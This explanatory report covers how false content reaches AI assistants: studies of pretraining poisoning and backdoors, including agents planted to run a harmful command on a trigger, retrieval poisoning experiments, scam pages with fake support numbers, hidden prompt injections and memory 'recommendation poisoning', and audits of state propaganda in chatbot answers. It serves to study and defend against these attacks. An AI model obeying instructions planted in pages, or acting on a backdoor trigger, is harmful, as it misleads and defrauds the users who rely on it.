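About one warning in five was therefore a false alarm. A hospital could have a person review the flagged answers, but the filter would still miss 8% of the harmful content. The filter also depends on the graph being correct and up to date, and the graph may not include a new treatment yet. The shop has an easier task because it can compare any load limit in an answer with a single field in a checked database.

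### What survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned text. They then put the models through ordinary post-training with clean examples.

One set of poisoned documents promoted 50 false factual comparisons and 50 arbitrary product preferences, such as one brand of printer over another. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted claims more often than clean models did. When a user asked whether Texas was larger than California, for example, one model wrongly said no and gave invented areas for both states. The attack used no trigger, so anyone who asked the question could get the false answer.

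An attempt to disable the models' safety training did not survive post-training, probably because safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly contradict the planted behaviour. Ordinary post-training probably doesn't cover the area of Texas, so it is unlikely to change the model's answer. A false load limit would be just as unlikely to come up.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens. If they divided these evenly among their 100 claims, each claim had about a million, as many as Alber and colleagues used for vaccines. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only with a trigger that produces gibberish, an effect that persisted at 0.001%, so the minimum needed to instil a false belief is unknown. They measured which of two prepared answers a model rated as more probable, which doesn't show how often the model would state the falsehood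 in its own words.

Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of the whole. But Carlini and colleagues, who produced the 6.5% estimate, doubt that anyone could achieve it in practice. An attacker promoting one claim would need far less text than one promoting 100.

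A study from October 2026 tested persistence in agents, which are models that carry out actions on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a trigger at 0.1% of the pretraining text and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. When the trigger was present, an affected agent could run a harmful command. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it ran the command at least once:

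| Parameters | Prompts with at least one harmful command |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

All three models read the same amount of text, so the difference comes from their size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through later training. With another kind of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. The attack still had some effect on that model when 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study. On standard tests, the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

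These results make it harder to rely on post-training as a defence. They are less relevant to misleading answers, because the planted behaviour was an action rather than an answer. Even the largest of these models is also far smaller than current commercial systems.

### Filtering, deduplication and retraining

Developers filter pretraining text to remove spam, toxic passages and broken formatting. A filter that looks for improbable word sequences might catch gibberish, but "This ladder holds 200 kg" reads normally even if it is false, and software can only detect the error if it has the true figure. Zhang and colleagues expect planted claims to pass most filters for this reason, though they did not test any. Stricter rules would also remove more honest text, and nobody can read trillions of tokens.

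Deduplication removes repeated text, so an attacker gains little by copying one page thousands of times. It does little against pages that make the same claim in different words, and may even help them. Suppose 40 shops have copied the manufacturer's accurate description of the ladder, and an attacker has written ten different pages that falsely give 200 kg. Reducing the 40 copies to one raises the share of false pages from 10 in 50 to 10 in 11. To avoid this, developers could record how many sites published each claim before they remove the copies.

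Further training on clean text can weaken a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching trigger faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They tried only three mixtures and could not explain the differences. To correct a false belief, the clean text would have to include the true fact, so the developer must know what to correct. Training a new model without the poisoned documents would be more reliable, but someone would have to find them first, and retraining a large model is very expensive.

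Churina and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model without retraining it. While the model processed the question, they replaced part of its internal activity with that of a clean copy, which restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This helps show where in the model the change took place, but it makes little sense as a defence, since anyone who has a clean copy can use that instead.

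Developers can inspect both the data and the finished model after training, which gives them one advantage over attackers, who must choose their text beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless triggers in their own training data and check which ones survive. This test would give better evidence about large commercial models than experiments on small ones.

The shop can't inspect or retrain a commercial model, but having the model answer from the shop's checked database also limits the damage from anything false it learned about ladders in training.

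### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had bought expired domains to poison two of the image datasets. They found one suspicious domain in the first, but its new owner was only using it to show advertisements. In the second, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The search did not cover text, and its data end in August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

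In the later experiments, researchers planted the poison themselves. The results show that such attacks can work on the models tested, but do not document an outsider corrupting a commercial model. Confirming a real case would be difficult because an investigator would have to find the false text, show that the model learned from it and show that its author intended this. Even for "vegetative electron microscopy", an accidental error with very distinctive wording, researchers could identify only a likely source. Most commercial training data are secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

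Poisoning is also a slow and uncertain way to mislead an assistant that searches the web, because the attacker has to wait for the next training run and the text may not be included in it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the safe use of these models in clinics, says that hostile instructions hidden in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents. A false load limit can also reach the assistant through retrieved text, on a page published only the day before.

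## False web pages written for AI systems to find

Suppose the shop lets its assistant search the web when the shop's records don't answer a question. On Monday somebody publishes a review claiming that the ladder holds 200 kg, and on Tuesday the assistant gives a customer that figure. Only the text in the model's context has changed, and without the search the model would still guess 120 kg. The review is a planted page if its author published it so that AI systems would retrieve it and repeat its claims.

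### Why one page can be enough

A planted page changes an answer only if the search selects it and the model relies on it. Both are more likely when the question is narrow. If the search software passes the five best matches to the model, a new page on a subject that 10,000 pages discuss has to outrank almost all of them to be included. If only three other pages mention a particular ladder's load limit, the new page is included even if it ranks last.

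Such a question is a data void, meaning that so few reliable pages address it that a handful of bad ones can supply the answer. A void can last for years when hardly anyone writes about the subject, or for a day when, for example, a ladder goes on sale before the manufacturer has put its product sheet online. Scammers, marketers and state propaganda networks can fill a void on purpose, and someone who publishes a chatbot's mistake can fill one by accident.

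In a void, the model has probably also learned little that contradicts the page, so a single passage can easily decide the answer.

A search engine would list the review as one result among ten, and the customer could see that it was anonymous. The assistant states that the ladder holds 200 kg without showing how thin the evidence is. In the BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Lily Ray, who runs a consultancy on AI search and search engine optimisation (making pages rank higher), describes this as a move towards "one true answer". She and other search specialists say that AI tools often repeat information from a single web page or social media post.

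Zou, Geng and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They added five false texts per question to databases of millions of texts, and the models gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection, because five texts about the right subject outrank millions about other things. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question. The models in the first study are now old, and its researchers put their texts straight into the database. On the open web, a page must first be crawled, pass a spam filter and outrank competing pages, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often planted pages succeed there.

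A newer commercial test also skipped those obstacles. Fractl, a marketing agency, put an invented company into simulated search results and asked nine models for recommendations. Six recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Fractl has an interest in showing that such recommendations matter, but the result is plausible because a model that only reads search results has few ways to tell a small real company from an invented one with a good description.

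### The hot dog contest

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the method on the live web. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist and put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part.

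Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, but Claude was not. Claude may have identified the page as a joke, which would be a reason to trust it more, but its search may also never have returned the page.

The chatbots that repeated the claim sometimes added that it might be a joke. Germain then edited the page to say it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to present the claim more seriously. Chatbots also repeated claims from a second false page, about traffic police who hula-hoop. Germain asked his questions several times and had other people ask them too, but his report gives no success rate. The Gemini app didn't cite its sources, so users had no link to check.

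AI answers are easy to manipulate when the topic is invented. Nobody else had written about the contest, so Germain's page had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject. No true ranking existed, so no page could contradict him and no model could have learned the right answer. The site's popularity mattered little, since Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that it doesn't get much traffic.

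The experiment therefore shows that one page can supply the answer when no other page does, but it does not show how many pages it would take to displace a true answer. A false load limit for an obscure ladder is close to the hot dog case, unlike a false capital of France. The BBC also reports finding real cases in which ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews gave manipulated answers about health and personal finance, where accurate pages do exist.

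The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but Germain describes live web search. The difference matters for repairing the damage, because with live search a planted page stops affecting answers once the search no longer returns it.

News coverage soon supplied the missing information. A reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok about the contest and posted the answer, which described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and his article as a deliberate fake. A false load limit for one ladder model would not attract that kind of attention and could stay online for years.

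### Google's revised spam policy

Google told Germain that the ranking systems behind its AI search features keep results "99% spam-free". Even if that is right on average across all searches, spam could dominate the results for a large share of rare, narrow questions without changing the average much, because most searches concern subjects with many good pages.

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam that opens its spam policies. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one also covers attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update applies existing rules and adds no new ones. Google called it a clarification of work it had been doing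 for some time. A follow-up BBC report on 20 May found evidence that people were still using the same techniques.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Several of the listed practices could help a planted page, such as:

- showing search engines different content from what people see
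- buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation
- producing large numbers of pages mainly to influence rankings

A single, visible page with a false load limit uses none of these techniques. It could still count as spam under the general definition if its author wrote it to manipulate AI answers, but a reviewer can't tell the author's intent from the page. Google also has to notice a page before it can penalise it, and the hot dog article worked in less than a day.

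The new wording covers AI answers in Google Search. It doesn't apply to OpenAI or Perplexity, which must decide for themselves which pages to exclude.

### False support numbers

Scammers make money by planting web pages with false airline phone numbers for chatbots to find. People who ask a chatbot for an airline's number often have an urgent problem and expect to be asked for personal details when they call.

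In September 2026 the security company Vigilance Security described a scam campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the scammers published posts, PDF files, reviews and fake help pages with phone numbers, email addresses and login pages they controlled. They used the names of at least 374 companies, including Delta Air Lines, Lufthansa, Bank of America and Airbnb. One example was a false support number for HP printers.

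Vigilance found tens of thousands of such pages. Its researchers called some of the phone numbers, and the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or bank account, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*. The conversation could then turn to payment card details. These calls are the strongest evidence because they show that at least some of the numbers led to scammers.

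The figure of 374 comes from Vigilance, which has a commercial interest in the threat. It counts companies whose names appeared in the campaign and doesn't show how often chatbots passed on a false phone number. The number of victims is unknown, although IlSoftware.it mentions reports of payment information stolen after calls to numbers that AI systems had supplied.

Earlier findings make the account more credible. Aurascape (2025), another security company, reported in December that it had found false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. It believed this was the first real campaign of its kind. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the systems affected.

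Scammers may favour university and government sites because search engines trust them. According to its spam policies, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain. This is sensible for honest sites, but it can let a file on a hacked university server benefit from the university's reputation at first. Spreading the same number across forums and reviews also makes several sources seem to agree. These posts all come from one author, so they count as one source when someone checks the number.

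Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces a scammer's phone number in a Google AI Overview to planted PDF files. The Overview displayed the number as a main contact, next to genuine advice that probably made it more convincing. The campaign targeted people trying to report fraud, for example on Apple Pay or Venmo, so they had often already lost money.

A wrong phone number in an AI answer doesn't prove that someone planted it. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, asked six AI models for its phone number. Four gave a number, and only one was correct (Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*). Some of the wrong numbers may have been guesses or outdated entries. To show that someone planted a number, an investigator has to find it on a page the company doesn't control and then learn who answers it.

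Models also invent details about companies when no false reports exist. Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation software, created a fictional brand called Xarumei and asked several AI systems 56 questions about it, some about events that never took place. In the first phase, Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the 56 correctly. Tests of planted pages need a baseline like this, because without one, testers may blame the pages for errors the models would have made anyway.

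Planted pages can also lead people to harmful software. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that criminals had copied the websites of popular computer utilities, and AI systems recommended the fake sites to people who asked about those tools. The downloads gave the attackers access to the victims' computers. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites* adds that it is unclear how the criminals got the AI systems to mention the sites.

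### Risky shops in answers about 151 brands

The best data on how often chatbots show doubtful websites comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters. In September 2026, it worked with Gauge, which sells analysis of AI search, to ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. Each chatbot answered all 755 questions three times, for a total of 2,265 answers per chatbot. The researchers then checked all 4,437 websites in the answers.

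| Chatbot | Answers with at least one risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

The gap between Perplexity and Gemini is too large to plausibly be due to chance. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, Podqi's analysts couldn't explain it.

Podqi classed 718 sites as "risky", but only 351 were suspected fakes, and the other 367 were dead domains (unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026)). A customer can't lose money on a dead domain, but somebody may buy it later and open a fake shop there, much as people who bought expired domains could have changed the pictures in old training sets. Because the 9% average for the three chatbots includes dead domains, it is an upper limit on how often they showed a suspected fake, and the true share is probably well below it.

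The chatbots presented the risky site as a place to shop in 57% of the affected answers, mentioned it without comment in 34% and gave a warning in 9%. So about 5% of all answers recommended a fake or dead shop. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its affected answers, compared with 2% for Perplexity. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that copies were common on cut-price marketplaces but still cited a dead domain as a source.

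When Podqi asked for a brand's regional websites, 16% of answers contained a risky site, compared with 6% when it asked where to buy the brand. About 40 of the brands have no regional shops, so for them the question about regional websites is a data void and contains a false assumption. A domain that combines the brand's name with a country's name matches such a question almost perfectly. When Podqi asked where to buy a brand, only one in 82 answers with a risky site included a warning.

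Large brands appeared with risky sites about half as often as the others, probably because their official sites and major retailers take up more of the search results. The shop's ladder manufacturer would be closer to the small brands.

Podqi has an interest in these results, and one of the brands, Madhappy, is its client, as Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) points out. Podqi also wrote the questions and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. Different AI models classified the websites in the two rounds of testing. The percentages therefore describe this set of brands and questions and shouldn't be applied to everyday shopping.

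Perplexity replied that it is consistently the most accurate AI in research tests, but did not explain why it had named the wrong website as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy. Google said Gemini displays links so that users can check its answers, and OpenAI said it continues to improve its protections.

In a larger test in July, a firm called Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Roughly one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, compared with 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Neither test shows how many of the bad addresses came from planted pages. Some probably came from old articles, and others from the model itself.

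In 2025 the security company Netcraft found that attackers can exploit web addresses that a model hallucinates. It asked the GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands and received 131 links. About 30% pointed to unregistered or inactive domains, according to Knutsson in *How AI chatbots are helping hackers target your banking accounts*. Anyone who registers one of those domains can put up a false login page and wait for a model to suggest the address again.

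### Honest optimisation and self-serving rankings

Companies have good reasons to help AI systems read their websites. If the ladder's manufacturer puts "150 kg (330 lb)" in plain text next to the product number, a chatbot is more likely to find the right limit than if the figure appears only in a photograph of the label. It also leaves less missing information for anyone else to supply. This work is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). According to the software vendor Birdeye, Google published its own guide to optimising for AI features in the same week as its new wording on spam.

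The line between optimisation and deception depends on whether the claims are true and whether readers can tell who made them:

| What the manufacturer does | Assessment |
|---|---|
| States the correct load limit clearly on its product page | Honest |
| Asks a retailer to correct an old figure | Honest |
| Publishes a list of the best ladders under its own name and puts its own first | Biased, but a reader can see why |
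| Publishes the same list on a website that looks independent | Deceptive, even if each figure is right |
| Claims a limit of 200 kg | Deceptive and dangerous |

The third row becomes a problem when a chatbot summarises the list. A customer who visits the page sees the manufacturer's name at the top and allows for its bias. If the chatbot reports only that the ladder is "rated the best for home use", the customer has no reason to suspect bias. The answer is misleading because it leaves out who wrote the list, even though the page names the manufacturer.

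Germain's hot dog page was also a self-serving ranking, and he says he reviewed dozens of examples in which AI tools promoted businesses after similar manipulation. How common this is is unclear. Many of the people who monitor it, including Ray, sell advice on search, so they benefit if companies believe that AI recommendations are valuable and easy to influence. Their expertise is still useful because they see the tactics their clients and competitors use.

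### Instructions hidden in pages

Some pages contain commands for the model, with or without false facts. Security researchers call this prompt injection. eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* explains that the method works because models have difficulty separating trusted instructions from untrusted outside content. In the attack it describes, a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a page, and hidden instructions on that page can add false warnings or links to scam sites to the summary.

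False facts need a different remedy from hidden instructions because the model only has to accept them, not obey them. A model that never followed commands in web pages would still repeat a false limit of 200 kg. A fact-checker that compared every number with the label would miss an instruction to recommend a particular shop, because it contains no number. Aurascape draws the same distinction in its report on airline numbers, where the attackers changed the content of the web and gave the models no commands.

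Hidden instructions may also affect more than one answer. *Google ai search spam policy* (2026), a copy of a Verge report hosted at thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes "recommendation poisoning", in which a page contains an instruction for a model to remember a website as an authority. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, this instruction could affect its answers to later questions about other subjects.

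Google's policies ban text that people can't easily see and that serves only to manipulate search engines. But websites also hide text for good reasons, such as descriptions for blind visitors who use screen readers. Software that deleted all invisible text would remove those descriptions along with any hidden commands meant for AI systems.

If the shop suspects a hidden instruction, it should look at the saved passage exactly as the model received it, because the same page may show only an ordinary ladder review in a browser.

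## How far state propaganda reaches chatbot answers

Governments also publish pages that AI systems may find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network started in April 2022 and targets 49 countries in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

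Few people read these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The group concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models rather than people, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Members of the group were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they wrote of a "potential intent".

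NewsGuard cites a Moscow talk by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, as evidence of the Pravda network's intent. Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But he built his own network of fake news sites, so his talk is weak evidence of what the people behind Pravda want. They may have other reasons to publish in bulk. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors often cited Pravda sites, which may help content from sanctioned outlets such as RT get around restrictions.

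Russia isn't the only government to have funded such pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes how an advertising firm used Israeli government money to build a website for a fake American think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days. That is evidence of considerable effort, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

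### NewsGuard's audits

For its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It wrote three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" one was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.

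The leading prompts are realistic, because people who have seen a false story online may well ask about it as though it were true. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. Some neutral questions also drew false answers. Four chatbots said that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited Pravda articles.

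Malign prompts measure a different risk, that people will use a chatbot's answers to mislead others. The people who write these prompts already know what they want the chatbot to say, so the answers don't mislead them.

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, whatever their source. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with August 2024. The table adds figures from its June 2025 report and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-answers.

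| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Refuted the claim | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the share of refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, which NewsGuard attributes to their adoption of web search. The result also depends on the month chosen, since comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost no increase in false answers.

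NewsGuard reported "fail rates" of 40% in June and 25% in July. These rates count non-answers as well as false answers, so an assistant fails if it says it can't confirm a story, even though that doesn't give the user a false belief.

### The Harvard Misinformation Review study

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less cause for alarm. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia.

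Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. None of these links appeared in answers about the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of successful grooming and conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly where a data void leaves them few reliable pages to use.

The sample is smaller than it looks because all 34 links came from five combinations of question and chatbot, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Copilot accounted for 28 of them, and for three questions it linked to Pravda all eight times. As in Saturn's test of financial questions, repeating the same questions provides little information about other subjects.

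Data voids and deliberate influence can also both be part of the explanation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how disinformation can exploit voids once fringe outlets have spread a story widely. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda would concentrate on niche subjects if it were trying to exploit voids, whereas it republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without targeting them. The study explains why a Pravda page reached the model better than it explains the publisher's motives.

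### How the prompts change the result

Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones. A test that uses all three equally, as NewsGuard did, gives a rate of 33%. A test with only neutral questions gives 10% for the same chatbot and claims. The percentages are invented, but the two studies differed in this way. NewsGuard asked *why* Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had.

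Including three well-known claims also lowered the Harvard study's rate, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had concerned NewsGuard's five claims, the chatbots would have repeated those claims in only 21 of 160 answers (13%). The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording, the chatbots tested, the scoring or the date.

NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. But NewsGuard's published rules put refutations in a separate category, so the criticism applies at most to claims repeated with a warning.

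The date of a test may also affect the result. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March 2025, two weeks after one of the Pravda articles about the burned effigy. In November, in a small retest described by the Australian university UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called the story false and linked to fact-checkers. Timing can't be the only reason for the difference, though, because NewsGuard already considered the story widely debunked when it ran its test.

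### Citing, repeating and refuting

An answer can cite a propaganda site without repeating its claim, repeat the claim without citing the site, or cite the site in order to refute it. The Harvard study's figures show how little the number of links says about the number of false answers:

| | Supports the false claim | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Links to Pravda** | 4 | 30 |
| **Does not link to Pravda** | 17 | 365 |

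Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Searching the answers for Pravda links would have missed all 14 and flagged 30 answers that didn't support the claim.

Some of those 30 answers did not clearly refute the false claim. Ten said that reports conflicted, which may leave a reader thinking the claim has a fair chance of being true. Another ten called it unverified, and nine connected it with disinformation. Only one identified Pravda itself as a disinformation outlet, so a reader of the other 29 might follow the link and take the site for an ordinary news source.

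NewsGuard's March audit has a similar gap. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all the answers linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 of the repetitions had no such link. The chatbots may have found those claims on the sites Pravda copies from. The 33.6% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had published, not how often Pravda was the cause.

Forum AI found that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy, The Straits Times reported. These citations don't necessarily mean that the chatbots repeated propaganda, because an answer may cite Russia's RT simply to report what the Russian government says.

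### Thirty questions on newer claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a more recent test, which NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. It covered 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, but no malign prompt. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

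An answer counted as a refutation only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. If it did none of these, it counted as a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots refuted the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. All six, for example, rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

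NPR said the chatbots did "surprisingly well" because researchers had feared that governments would poison their answers, and because the chatbots completely failed less often than ordinary search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one accurate link was enough to pass. Since this standard is lenient towards search engines, the chatbots' better result is fairly strong evidence in their favour.

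The refutation rate is about the same as the 75% in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, which NewsGuard presented as a 25% fail rate. The two tests used different claims and rules, so we can't tell from them whether chatbots improved over the year.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they refuted most of the narratives, but they failed completely more often than the search results. Google's summaries were the best of the three products, while Bing's usually failed to refute the narrative. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

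Some muddled answers contained useful warnings, but so late that readers could miss them. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point* in its first paragraph, though *Le Point* had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones. The sources may have misled it, but the questions with many state-aligned sources may also have had few reliable ones. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

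### The hours before a fact-check

A false story in the news can create a data void that closes within days. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, an X account posted a video in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports that the man in the video was not the student whose name the account used, and that the real student told a fact-checking site Talarico had never abused him.

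The video had more than 850,000 views in its first 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Hany Farid, an expert on AI fakes, judged that it was probably AI-generated. Researchers from three organisations linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had spread a similar accusation against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

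When NewsGuard asked about the accusation, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, and the tools then cited the fact-checks. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked. That is probably true, but a lack of reliable information is a good reason for a chatbot to say that nobody has confirmed the accusation. NewsGuard's scoring rules could count such an answer as a failure, although it may be the most accurate one possible in the first hours after an accusation appears.

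Tests that start after a story has been debunked can miss most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story for 12 hours and then starts answering correctly, and 40% of the people who ever ask about the story ask during that time. They would all receive a false answer, but a test one week later would find no errors. To measure that harm, testers would have to ask the same question every few hours from the moment a story appears and save the sources each time.

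Fact-checks don't always stop models from repeating false claims. In an analysis dated 28 August 2026, the charity Full Fact asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

### Evidence of influence through training

A link to a Pravda page shows that the page came up in a search, not that the model learned anything from Pravda in training. Reports often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said that Pravda articles had entered the chatbots' training data, whereas NewsGuard's report opens by referring to their "retrieved data". NewsGuard later discusses training, but its audit didn't test for it. The Harvard study also counted links, so it is a poor test of what the models learned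 in training.

A better test would be to switch off the chatbot's search and ask about a false claim with a distinctive detail, such as the story that Zelensky spent 14.2 million euros on a retreat once used by Hitler. Testers could compare a model whose training data end before the story appeared with a later version. If only the later version gave the figure when the question left it out, it almost certainly learned the figure in training. The source could be Russian state media or a fact-check that quoted the story.

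Researchers could search an open model's training text for Pravda pages. The most convincing evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with the network's pages and one without, and comparing their answers. Churina, Zhang and their colleagues showed that training on false statements can change a model's answers, but they used their own statements rather than Pravda's pages.

The network publishes enough text to make the question worth testing. If its 3.6 million articles a year averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of a training set of 10 trillion. That is far more text than the 250 documents that planted a trigger in the largest poisoning experiment. But the articles cover many stories in dozens of languages, and deduplication would probably remove a large part of the text because much of it is copied.

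Some evidence suggests that governments can influence models by controlling the media in their language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. If the models had no access to search, this difference would point to training. But favouring a government in tone is different from repeating a particular false story. Wack and other researchers found that models may answer questions about such stories much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data.

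## AI-written errors that return as sources

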